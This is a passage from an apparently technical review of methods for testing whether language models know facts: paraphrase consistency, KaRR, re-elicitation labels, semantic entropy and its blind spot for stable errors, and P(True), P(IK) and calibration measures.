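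Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up passages before it answers, scored between 0.74 and 0.77. These scores are weak evidence of what Atlas itself stores, since the base version's score fell to 0.60 without the passages.

Part of the inconsistency came from the test. Some templates produce awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". Some lists of answers contain both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model can give two true answers and still count as inconsistent. Hagström and colleagues found that both problems affected the scores of every model they tested.

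*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, on ordinary questions instead of templates. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks for equal meaning. Each model answered each wording once, using greedy decoding, and a grader marked the answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

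| GPT-4.1 on … | Correct in the original wording | Correct by majority over all wordings | Original verdict differs from the majority | At least two different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (popular errors) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |

Rewording the questions hardly changes overall accuracy because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, which may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing.

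Verdicts can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Qwen-3 1.7B had the highest rate of mixed verdicts on SimpleQA, 47.2%, but answered only about 1% of the questions correctly. Most of its changes were probably between a wrong answer and a refusal. These figures also miss some changes in the answer, because two different wrong answers receive the same verdict.

Faghih and colleagues treat the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording as an approximate upper limit on its knowledge. This share was up to about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) considers cases where a model answers the original question correctly but fails on a paraphrase, and also takes this as a sign that the model may know the fact. But a model could also answer one wording correctly by a lucky guess.

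Faghih and colleagues tried to recover the missing answers by having models write their own rewordings before answering. Six of seven models then answered more SimpleQA questions correctly, but some of them were guessing more. GPT-3.5 refused less often, so its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. It was right on 15% of the questions it attempted, down from 19%. GPT-4.1's result is more convincing because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points while its wrong answers stayed at about 50%.

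### Comparing the right answer with a baseline

The wording of a question can give away its answer. Yang, He and colleagues (2024), in *UniArk*, gave models templates such as "The official language of … is …" without naming the country, and the top answer still matched the correct one 5.2% of the time on average. A model's probability for the right answer is therefore more informative when we know how likely the model was to produce that answer from the wording alone.

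Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, built this comparison into a score called KaRR (Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio). It splits a fact into a subject s, a relation r and an object o, for example Shakespeare, occupation and playwright. It then uses three probabilities:

- P(o | s, r) is the probability of the right answer when the text gives both the subject and the relation, as in "Shakespeare worked as a …".
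- P(o | s) is the probability of the same answer when the text names Shakespeare but the relation varies, as in "Shakespeare married a …".
- P(o | r) is the probability of the same answer when the text asks for an occupation but the person varies, as in "Dante worked as a …".

Each probability covers many wordings and several names for the same thing, so "dramatist" counts as well as "playwright". The score is the geometric mean of two ratios:

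KaRR = √( P(o | s, r)/P(o | s) × P(o | s, r)/P(o | r) ).

Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its score exceeds 22. They chose 22 to make the share of facts counted as known for GPT-2 XL match the share that human raters found on a sample of 200 facts, so the threshold may not suit other models.

To check the KaRR score, the researchers asked three people to write prompts about 410 facts and three others to rate GPT-2 XL's answers. The ratings' rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.43 with KaRR, 0.22 with Consistent-Acc, and 0.32 with a plain average of the right answer's probability over several wordings. The researchers call 0.43 strong. Ignoring ties, it means KaRR and the raters would put two facts in the same order about 72% of the time.

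They also tested KaRR on false facts, made by replacing the right answer with a common wrong one. KaRR accepted 1.9% of these, and Consistent-Acc accepted 2.7%. The plain average accepted none, but it accepted only 7.5% of the true facts, while KaRR accepted 16.9%.

These baselines don't remove every kind of guess. A model that infers "Sweden" from Astrid Lindgren's name will give "Sweden" a higher probability after her name than after most other names, and a higher probability in a sentence about her birth than in other sentences about her. Guessing from the name therefore raises both ratios.

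A model can also fail KaRR on a fact because the answer is common. Suppose model A always gives "white" as the colour of the Sun, so P(o | s, r) is 1. If "white" has a probability of 0.25 in sentences about the colour of other things and 0.01 in other sentences about the Sun, the score is 1/√(0.25 × 0.01) = 20. Model A fails even though P(o | s, r) is already as high as it can be. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which researchers can't always get from a commercial model.

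### Asking again after a wrong answer

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses rewordings to separate hallucinations about facts that a model can produce from those about facts that it can't. The researchers define a hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing doubt. They found that 15% of 91 papers on hallucination concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, most without checking whether a different prompt would fix the error.

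Their re-elicitation test asks a question again under many conditions, none of which may add a hint, and compares every answer with the key. If the model answers the original question correctly, there is no error to explain. Otherwise the question gets one of three labels:

| Label | Rule |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | the model answers correctly under at least one condition |
| Expressed uncertainty | the model never answers correctly, but expresses doubt at least once |
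| Confabulation | the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt |

"Semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two" although they know that Noah took them. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false stories that some patients tell to fill gaps in memory. A model counts as confabulating whether its wrong answer changes from yellow to orange to red or is always yellow.

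Kim and colleagues used questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, two fairly small open models. Their conditions combined three things:

- **Wordings:** 30 paraphrases of each question.
- **Instructions:** three that asked only for a short answer, and in a second version of the test a fourth that invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.
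- **Decoding settings:** greedy decoding, plus sampling at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7, each with the draw restricted to the most probable tokens that together make up 80% or 95% of the probability.

If the researchers ran every combination, the paraphrases alone produced 450 answers per question in the first version and 600 in the second. The table breaks down the errors by label for the tests with ten paraphrases.

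| Version of the test | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an invitation to say "I don't know" | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| With the invitation | 64% | 4% | 32% |

In both versions, the model could produce the right answer to more than 60% of the questions it had first got wrong. The researchers chose the questions to cover all the labels, so the shares may differ for other questions. The invitation changed the label of most confabulations, which suggests that the models often had some doubt but no occasion to express it. But a single "I don't know" under any condition is enough for the uncertainty label, so 32% doesn't mean that the models usually expressed doubt on those questions.

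In the Sun example, model A makes no error under this test, and model B's error is a confabulation. Model C's error is a semantic illusion if the original question is one of the two wordings it answered with "yellow" under greedy decoding. Model D's label depends on the decoding settings. Its greedy answers are all "yellow", so its error is a confabulation if only those count, but it is a semantic illusion if sampled answers also count, because five of them are "white".

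### Why more wordings can only help the model

A failure counts as a confabulation only if the model answers every wording of the question incorrectly. One correct answer makes it a semantic illusion. If a researcher adds an eleventh wording and the model answers it correctly, the fact moves from "inaccessible" to "accessible", and later wrong answers can't move it back. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that prompting can't reach.

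The labels changed little after about ten paraphrases. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed with those from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels also varied less than the text of the answers. Llama gave identical answers across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. The researchers recommend about ten paraphrases with greedy or low-temperature decoding.

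Ten paraphrases are usually enough to detect a typical semantic illusion, but not one that very few wordings reveal. In the median case, Gemma answered about five of the 30 paraphrases correctly (17%) and Llama about four (13%). A random ten would include at least one of five successful wordings 89% of the time, and at least one of four 82% of the time. If only one of the 30 works, a random ten will miss it two times out of three. The kappa of 0.8 measures agreement between labels based on ten paraphrases and labels based on the full 30, which include those ten, so it can't show how many labels would change with more than 30 wordings.

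Lucky guesses, like extra wordings, increase the number of facts that pass the re-elicitation test. The test accepts a fact after one correct answer, as the lowest "known" grade in SliCK does, so it is just as vulnerable to guessing. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on inaccessible facts only if the correct answers weren't guesses. On easily guessed questions, it could be far too low.

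Kim and colleagues calculate the proportion of correct answers but don't use it to separate the labels, so a fact that the model gets right in one wording out of 30 receives the same label as one it gets right in 25. A researcher can keep the proportion and treat the first case with more suspicion.

### Can a rewording add information?

The test depends on the assumption that a new wording only helps the model find what it already has. Kim and colleagues checked the paraphrases for hints and then measured how much each one changed the probability of the right answer A. For an original question Q and a rewording V, they calculated

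ΔI = log P(A | V) − log P(A | Q).

A rewording that doubled the probability of the right answer would have a ΔI of about 0.69. The measured values centred near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, although the models gave correct answers only for semantic illusions. The researchers conclude that the successful rewordings revealed knowledge the models already had.

This result rules out the possibility that paraphrases generally give the answer away, but individual successful ones still could. Most paraphrases of a semantic illusion fail, so the values could centre near zero even if the few successful ones contained a hint. A small change can also switch the greedy answer. If "white" rises from 0.34 to 0.36 while "yellow" stays at 0.35, the answer changes with a ΔI of only 0.06. A large ΔI would also be hard to interpret, because a wording that resembles the model's training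 text could raise the probability without containing a hint.

Yang and colleagues provide a counterexample from another set of paraphrases. They gave GPT-3.5 templates for 40 kinds of fact, with a description of each kind, and had it write 1,526 rewordings. Two of the original templates were "[X] plays [Y]" and "[X] is located in [Y]". The rewordings, unlike the originals, made clear that the first needed a musical instrument as its answer and the second a continent. If a model answered "France" to the original and "Europe" to the rewording, it would seem to have recovered a fact, when it had only learned what kind of answer was wanted.

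The same thing can easily happen with the Sun if one version of the question includes "from space" and another leaves it out. Faghih and colleagues' automatic check, which requires each version to imply the other, is meant to catch such changes. Having a person read the wordings that produced the right answer would also help. There are usually only a few, and a hint in a wording that failed can't have caused a false acceptance.

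### Which signals pick out which errors

Kim and colleagues then applied 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations to the labelled questions. The methods received only the original question, not the paraphrases or the labels. The table gives the averages for methods that rely on some measure of the model's uncertainty.

| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
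|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, no invitation to admit doubt | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with the invitation | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Errors corrected, no invitation | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Errors corrected, with the invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The methods corrected far more semantic illusions than confabulations, which supports the idea that the labels capture a real difference. The detection results are less clear because the miss rates had standard deviations above 20 percentage points across methods. The hardest errors to detect were apparently the confabulations that a model still made, without any sign of doubt, after being invited to express it. Half of these were missed.

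The researchers also compared three sources of uncertainty. Verbal signals, which come from doubt the model expresses in its answer, were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which by definition contain no such doubt. Methods that used semantic signals, which come from disagreement in meaning between several answers, corrected the most semantic illusions. Latent signals come from the model's internal states, and they detected confabulations better than the other two did. They also detected confabulations better than they detected semantic illusions, however many paraphrases the researchers used for labelling.

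These comparisons cover only two methods that use verbal signals, three that use semantic signals and four that use latent signals, and some methods belong to more than one group. The ranking could change with a different selection of methods or with larger models.

If a model confabulates only because it lacks a fact, supplying that fact should correct the answer. Methods that draw on outside sources corrected only about 20% of confabulations, which was more than any other group of methods but less than the share of semantic illusions they corrected. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added material often lacked the relevant fact. Methods that adjust the model's internal processing while it answers also corrected a few confabulations. One of these methods chooses among candidate answers, so the list may have supplied the right one. In cases the list doesn't explain, the model may have held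 a fact that none of the paraphrases, instructions or decoding settings brought out.

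## What does semantic entropy show?

A model that is guessing may give different answers to a question even if the wording stays the same. Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's sampled answers spread over different meanings, so it is low when nearly all of them mean the same thing. Like agreement between rewordings, it needs no answer key.

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, but applying it directly to a model's words can mislead. A model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half is uncertain only about phrasing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) therefore proposed, in *Semantic Uncertainty*, grouping answers by meaning before calculating entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) refined the method in the *Nature* paper *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

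### From sampled answers to a score

The procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher samples several answers, usually ten, to the same prompt.
2. A second language model sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true while the other was false.
3. The researcher estimates the probability P(Cₖ) of each group Cₖ.
4. The score is the entropy of these probabilities:

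SE = − Σₖ P(Cₖ) ln P(Cₖ).

The score is in nats if it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if all the answers fall into one group, and ln K if they are spread evenly over K groups.

The second model reads each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim. Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "White, although it looks yellow from the ground" entails "white", but "white" does not entail the longer answer, so a strict grader would put them in separate groups.

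There are two ways to carry out step 3. The likelihood-weighted formula uses the probability p(s) that the model assigns to each sampled answer s:

P(Cₖ) = (sum of p(s) over the answers in Cₖ) / (sum of p(s) over all sampled answers).

Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain many tokens. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the product. They say this correction has little theoretical justification.

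The counting formula uses only the number of answers in each group, nₖ, and the total number of answers, N:

P(Cₖ) = nₖ / N.

Counting works even if a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats if each phrase counts separately and 0.33 if the two Paris answers count as one.

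Unlike the later estimator, the 2023 paper's estimator averages −ln P(Cₖ) over the groups, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one, and the Paris example would score 1.20 instead of 0.33. The paper calls this estimator unbiased, but that would require averaging over the sampled answers rather than the groups. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticises the 2023 paper for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical grounding, and derives new estimators. Scores from different formulas aren't comparable, so a study should state which formula it used.

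### The Sun example

The table applies the counting formula to the four invented models, treating each colour as one meaning.

| Invented model | All 20 answers | Semantic entropy, all 20 answers | Semantic entropy, 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 white | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20 yellow | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 white, 10 yellow | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D | 5 of each colour | 1.39 | 1.26 |

The standard procedure uses only sampled answers, while the pool of 20 includes four greedy ones. This matters only for model D, whose score falls to 1.26 without the greedy answers.

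The standard procedure also uses a single wording. Suppose model C always answers "white" to two of the wordings and always "yellow" to the other two. Each wording then has a score of 0, and the conflict shows up only in the pooled score of 0.69. If C instead switches between "white" and "yellow" within each wording, every wording has a score above 0. With equal numbers of answers per wording, the pooled score is the average score within the wordings plus a part due to differences between them. The two parts are worth reporting separately.

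### The original evaluations

Both papers tested whether semantic entropy predicts wrong answers. They measured this with the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of models from 2022 that is no longer state of the art. With the 30-billion-parameter model and ten answers per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering. On TriviaQA, the ten answers had 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of the signal on that dataset came from the number of meanings rather than their probabilities.

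Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and arithmetic problems. They withheld the supporting passages to make the questions harder. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
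| P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy was clearly the best of the four methods, but with an AUROC of 0.79, it still ranks a correct and an incorrect answer in the wrong order about one time in five.

The researchers also adapted the method to longer texts. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split these into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The counting formula predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true did.

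Farquhar and colleagues want to detect errors they call confabulations, but they use the word differently from Kim and colleagues. They mean arbitrary wrong answers, which can change when the model gets the same prompt again. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim and colleagues would call that error a semantic illusion, because the model can produce the right answer. A model that always answers "yellow" confabulates under Kim and colleagues' definition but not under Farquhar and colleagues'.

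### Swapping "right" and "wrong"

Semantic entropy depends only on how a model's answers are distributed over meanings. If one model answers "white" 95% of the time and "yellow" 5% of the time, and another does the reverse, both have an entropy of 0.20 nats. Changing the cut-off, the number of samples or the estimator can't fix this, because the distribution contains no information about which answer is correct. Semantic entropy therefore can't distinguish stable knowledge from stable error, and it gives models A and B the same score.

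One could reply that stable answers are usually right, because different texts tend to repeat the same truth while mistakes vary, so a model trained on those texts should vary more when it is wrong. The AUROC of 0.79 supports this as a generalisation about ordinary questions. But the share of stable answers that are right depends on the model's accuracy and on how stable its errors are, and both vary with the questions.

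Suppose 90% of a model's correct answers and 20% of its wrong answers have low entropy. If the model answers 80% of the questions correctly, about 95% of its low-entropy answers are right. If it answers only 30% correctly, about 66% are right. If it answers 30% correctly and 60% of its wrong answers have low entropy, only 39% of its low-entropy answers are right. Popular errors are one obvious reason so many wrong answers might have low entropy.

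A high score is more informative, provided the groups are right and the question has only one correct answer. With ten answers and the counting formula, a score above 0.64 means that no more than seven of them agree. The model therefore isn't giving the right answer reliably, but we can't tell from the score whether it lacks the fact or whether the test failed to elicit it, as in the sotorasib example.

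Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit. They say that their method cannot detect consistent errors learned from training data and does not guarantee factuality. They describe their results as a lower bound on how well it detects arbitrary errors, because the wrong answers in their test included consistent ones. That is a fair defence of semantic entropy as a detector of arbitrary errors, but a researcher testing whether a model knows a fact has to deal with consistent errors too.

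### How often newer models make confident errors

The label-swapping argument shows that stable errors would escape detection, but not how common they are. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for one kind, confident errors on facts that the model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They asked the same questions after a new introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and collected the wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of these errors exceeded the cut-off for high certainty.

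Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the exercise with 56 more natural prompts. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are newer than the models in the original evaluations but still small. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Between 9% and 43% of the models' errors on known facts had high certainty. With semantic entropy alone, the share was 11% for base Mistral on TriviaQA and 31% for instruction-tuned Mistral on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google.

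These percentages are shares of the errors on facts the model knew, not of all its errors or all its answers. With one selection of the natural prompts, the base version of Mistral got about 9% of its known facts in Natural Questions wrong. Semantic entropy rated about a fifth of its errors on such facts as certain, which comes to roughly 2% of the known facts. But both studies leave out confident errors on facts the model never had, so they don't estimate how many errors semantic entropy would miss in total.

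The share also depends on the cut-off, so no particular percentage is a fixed property of a model. The researchers chose the cut-off that misclassified the fewest answers in a sample that was half errors and half correct answers. They got similar results over a range of cut-offs.

Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the figures. One example in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* is a question about the measure of the number of different species in an area. Gemma answered "species richness" with an entropy of 0, and the researchers counted this as a confident error because the answer in the key is "biodiversity", although "species richness" is the correct ecological term. When a key is wrong, a confident correct answer is counted as a confident error, so bad keys add to this category in particular.

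Noise doesn't explain all the confident errors, because they recur across prompts more often than chance would predict. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues took the errors on Natural Questions that semantic entropy rated as certain and compared them across different kinds of prompt. Of the errors that occurred under either of two kinds of prompt, 13–27% occurred under both, depending on the model. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 4–10%.

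Two further results suggest that better models won't automatically solve the problem. Gemma-2-27B made errors with about the same confidence as the 9-billion-parameter version. Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant, increased confidence in errors. About 20% of the Mistral base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

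The two studies confirm that a model can give a wrong answer with low entropy even when it can produce the right one. The models they tested were right under one prompt and confidently wrong under another, like the version of model C that changes its answer only when the wording changes. These results suggest a partial remedy, which is to pool answers over several prompts. Pooling would raise the entropy in such cases, but it wouldn't help with model B, which gives the same wrong answer every time.

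### Errors that follow from earlier errors

A false statement can make later errors more stable, because the model continues from it. Chakrabarti tested this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint. Qwen3 models wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with access to web search, marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim in an answer with that of the unsupported claims that followed it in an unbroken run.

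| Model | Mean entropy, first unsupported claim | Mean entropy, unsupported claims directly after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 34% |

The later claims also outnumbered the earlier ones by almost four to one (10,900 to 2,858), so most errors in this comparison were of the kind with lower entropy.

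The data do not fully support Chakrabarti's description of semantic entropy as going "blind" on these claims, because the comparison includes only unsupported claims. If the entropy of supported claims also falls as an answer goes on, semantic entropy might separate true claims from false ones just as well later in the text as at the start. An AUROC for each position would show whether it does, but the paper does not compare detectors directly.

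The theoretical part of the paper is close to the label-swapping argument. Chakrabarti compares the probability p_M(x) that a model gives a token x with the probability p_O(x) from a stronger reference model:

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x).

No calculation from p_M alone can recover δ, just as none from a model's answers alone can show which answer is right. Detecting a stable error requires an outside reference, such as an answer key or a better model.

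For short factual questions, a researcher can ask each question in a new conversation, so that an earlier wrong answer can't make later answers more consistent.

### Samples, temperature and cut-offs

Researchers usually estimate semantic entropy from ten sampled answers. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough to predict errors, but the counting formula underestimates entropy in small samples because they miss rare meanings. If a model chooses among four colours with equal probability, its true entropy is 1.39 nats, but the formula gives an average of 0.92 with four answers and 1.22 with ten. A model can also score 0 by chance. If it gives its main answer three-quarters of the time, it will give that answer ten times in a row about 6% of the time.

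In the two original papers, Kuhn and colleagues got the best predictions at a temperature of 0.5, which balanced variety against accuracy, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and didn't find the method particularly sensitive to such details. The score itself changes with temperature. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.90 nats, but it falls to 0.59 at 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at 2. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues found that more of Mistral's errors appeared certain at 0.5 than at 1.

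A cut-off therefore applies only to one temperature, one number of samples and one formula. It may not carry over between models either. In Chakrabarti's data, the mean entropy of a first unsupported claim was 0.365 for the smallest model and 0.255 for the largest, so a cut-off of 0.3 would fall between the two.

### Grouping errors and questions with several answers

If the grouping step separates answers that mean the same thing, the score is too high. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television service was launched. Some of its answers gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the program put them in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. If the grouping step merges answers with different meanings, the score is too low, and a guess can look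 like a stable answer.

Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping model by hand on 300 answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even one mistake can noticeably change a score. If ten answers all mean the same thing and the grouping model puts one in a group of its own, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If it splits them into two groups of five, the entropy rises to 0.69, the score of model C. Short answers in a fixed format reduce the problem. For a question like the colour of the Sun, a researcher can group the answers by hand.

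Questions with several right answers cause high entropy even if the grouping is perfect. A model that knows all six naturally occurring noble gases and names one at random has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79 nats, which is higher than model D's. Leaving "from space" out of the Sun question can have the same effect. Semantic entropy doesn't distinguish uncertainty caused by missing information (epistemic) from variation inherent in the data (aleatoric). The best remedy is to rewrite the question so that only one answer is right.

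### Cheaper estimates

Sampling ten answers to each question takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. This hardly matters for a few hundred test questions, but it does for a system that has to check every answer it gives.

Bayesian estimation gets more information from a small sample. It averages the entropy over all the distributions that could have produced the answers, giving more weight to the more likely ones, whereas the counting formula treats the observed shares as the true ones. Suppose a researcher assumes that the Sun question has four possible answers and, before seeing any, treats every division of probability among them as equally likely. If a model then answers "yellow" ten times out of ten, the expected entropy is 0.66 nats, and it falls to 0.46 after 20 out of 20. The counting formula gives 0 in both cases. The researcher can stop sampling as soon as the Bayesian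 estimate is precise enough, so easy cases need fewer answers. But the result depends on the starting assumption, and nobody knows how many answers are possible for an open question.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each training question, they recorded the hidden state at one point in the model, sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and calculated the semantic entropy. They split the entropy scores into "high" and "low" at the point that made the scores within each group as similar as possible, then trained the probe to predict the label. A trained probe needs only one pass through the model, without repeated sampling, and it can make its prediction before the model produces the first token of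 its answer.

On new kinds of question, these probes detected errors better than probes trained on answer correctness, but not as well as full sampling. They also need no answer key, even for training. Kossen and colleagues suggest that entropy is easier to read from hidden states than correctness is, because entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on outside facts. Because entropy doesn't depend on those facts, even a probe that predicted it perfectly would give models A and B the same score.

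## Can a model report whether it knows?

A researcher could ask a model to judge its answer, or to judge whether it can answer at all, instead of measuring how much its answers vary. The three common ways to do this each produce a number between 0 and 1, but the numbers mean different things.

### P(True), P(IK) and stated confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True), the model's probability that a given answer is correct. The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends the prompt with "The proposed answer is:". P(True) is the probability the model then gives to "(A)". The proposed answer usually comes from the model itself, but a researcher could also ask model B about "white", an answer it never gives.

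P(IK), short for "I know", is the predicted probability that the model can answer a question, made before it has proposed an answer. A prompt alone isn't enough here. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it in three steps:

1. They sampled 30 answers to each training question at a temperature of 1 and compared them with the key.
2. They turned each answer into a training example. If 20 of the 30 were correct, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with the label "I don't know".
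3. They fine-tuned the whole model so that the new output predicted the label from the question.

For that question, predicting q gives a training loss of −20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 20/30. A perfect P(IK) is therefore the share of sampled answers that are correct. If all 20 answers in the Sun example count as samples, a perfect P(IK) would be 1 for model A, 0 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.25 for D.

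A perfect P(IK) would thus separate A from B without an answer key for the Sun question, although the training questions need one. It would also count lucky guesses, as any tally of correct answers does. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three times in four.

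Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes in its reply. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) gives "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples. Researchers can collect it from any model that produces text, including commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. One prompt in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 9, while other researchers ask for a percentage.

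The meaning of a model's stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before any reasoning estimates the chance that the model will answer the question correctly, as P(IK) does, while confidence stated afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right, as P(True) does.

| Method | What the model receives | What the researcher reads | Probability that … |
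|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | question and proposed answer | probability of "(A) True" | this answer is correct |
| P(IK) | question only | the extra, trained output | a sampled answer from this model will be correct |
| Stated confidence | question and a request for a confidence score | the number or phrase in the reply | the answer is correct, or will be |

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct:

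P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

A model's confidence discriminates if it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Researchers usually measure this with the AUROC, calculated here from confidence instead of entropy.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts N answers into bins by confidence and compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin b, which holds n_b answers:

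ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|.

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)², where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both the ECE and the Brier score.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get five right, but report their confidence differently.

| Reported confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
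|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% for correct answers, 85% for wrong ones | 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 90% for correct answers, 10% for wrong ones | 0.10 | 1 | 0.01 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its reports can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The second is badly overconfident and has a worse Brier score, yet a cut-off of 90% would perfectly separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

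Discrimination matters more than calibration for sorting facts into "known" and "unknown", because a researcher can correct for overconfidence by raising the confidence cut-off. But finding the right cut-off requires a set of questions for which the researcher already has the correct answers.

### The original results

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Their accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above". A model can apparently compare several answers without being able to determine whether any of them is right.

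The researchers then had the models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school mathematics problems, programming tasks and passages with a missing word. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to be close to 50%, although it was noticeably higher for correct answers. Adding twenty solved examples improved calibration a lot but AUROC only a little. Across the five tasks, the 52-billion-parameter model's answers were far more likely to be correct if their P(True) was above 50%.

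P(True) improved further when the prompt included several of the model's own samples. For example, when the model was asked whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States, the prompt also showed that it had answered Thomas Jefferson twice, John Adams once and George Washington once. The gain was significant on tasks with short answers and smaller on tasks with long ones. In the Sun example, this would let model C compare "white" with "yellow". Model B would only see "yellow" five times, which would probably make it more confident.

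P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions but less so on other tasks. The table compares a 52-billion-parameter model that learned P(IK) from TriviaQA alone with one that learned it from the first four tasks. For the AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were correct.

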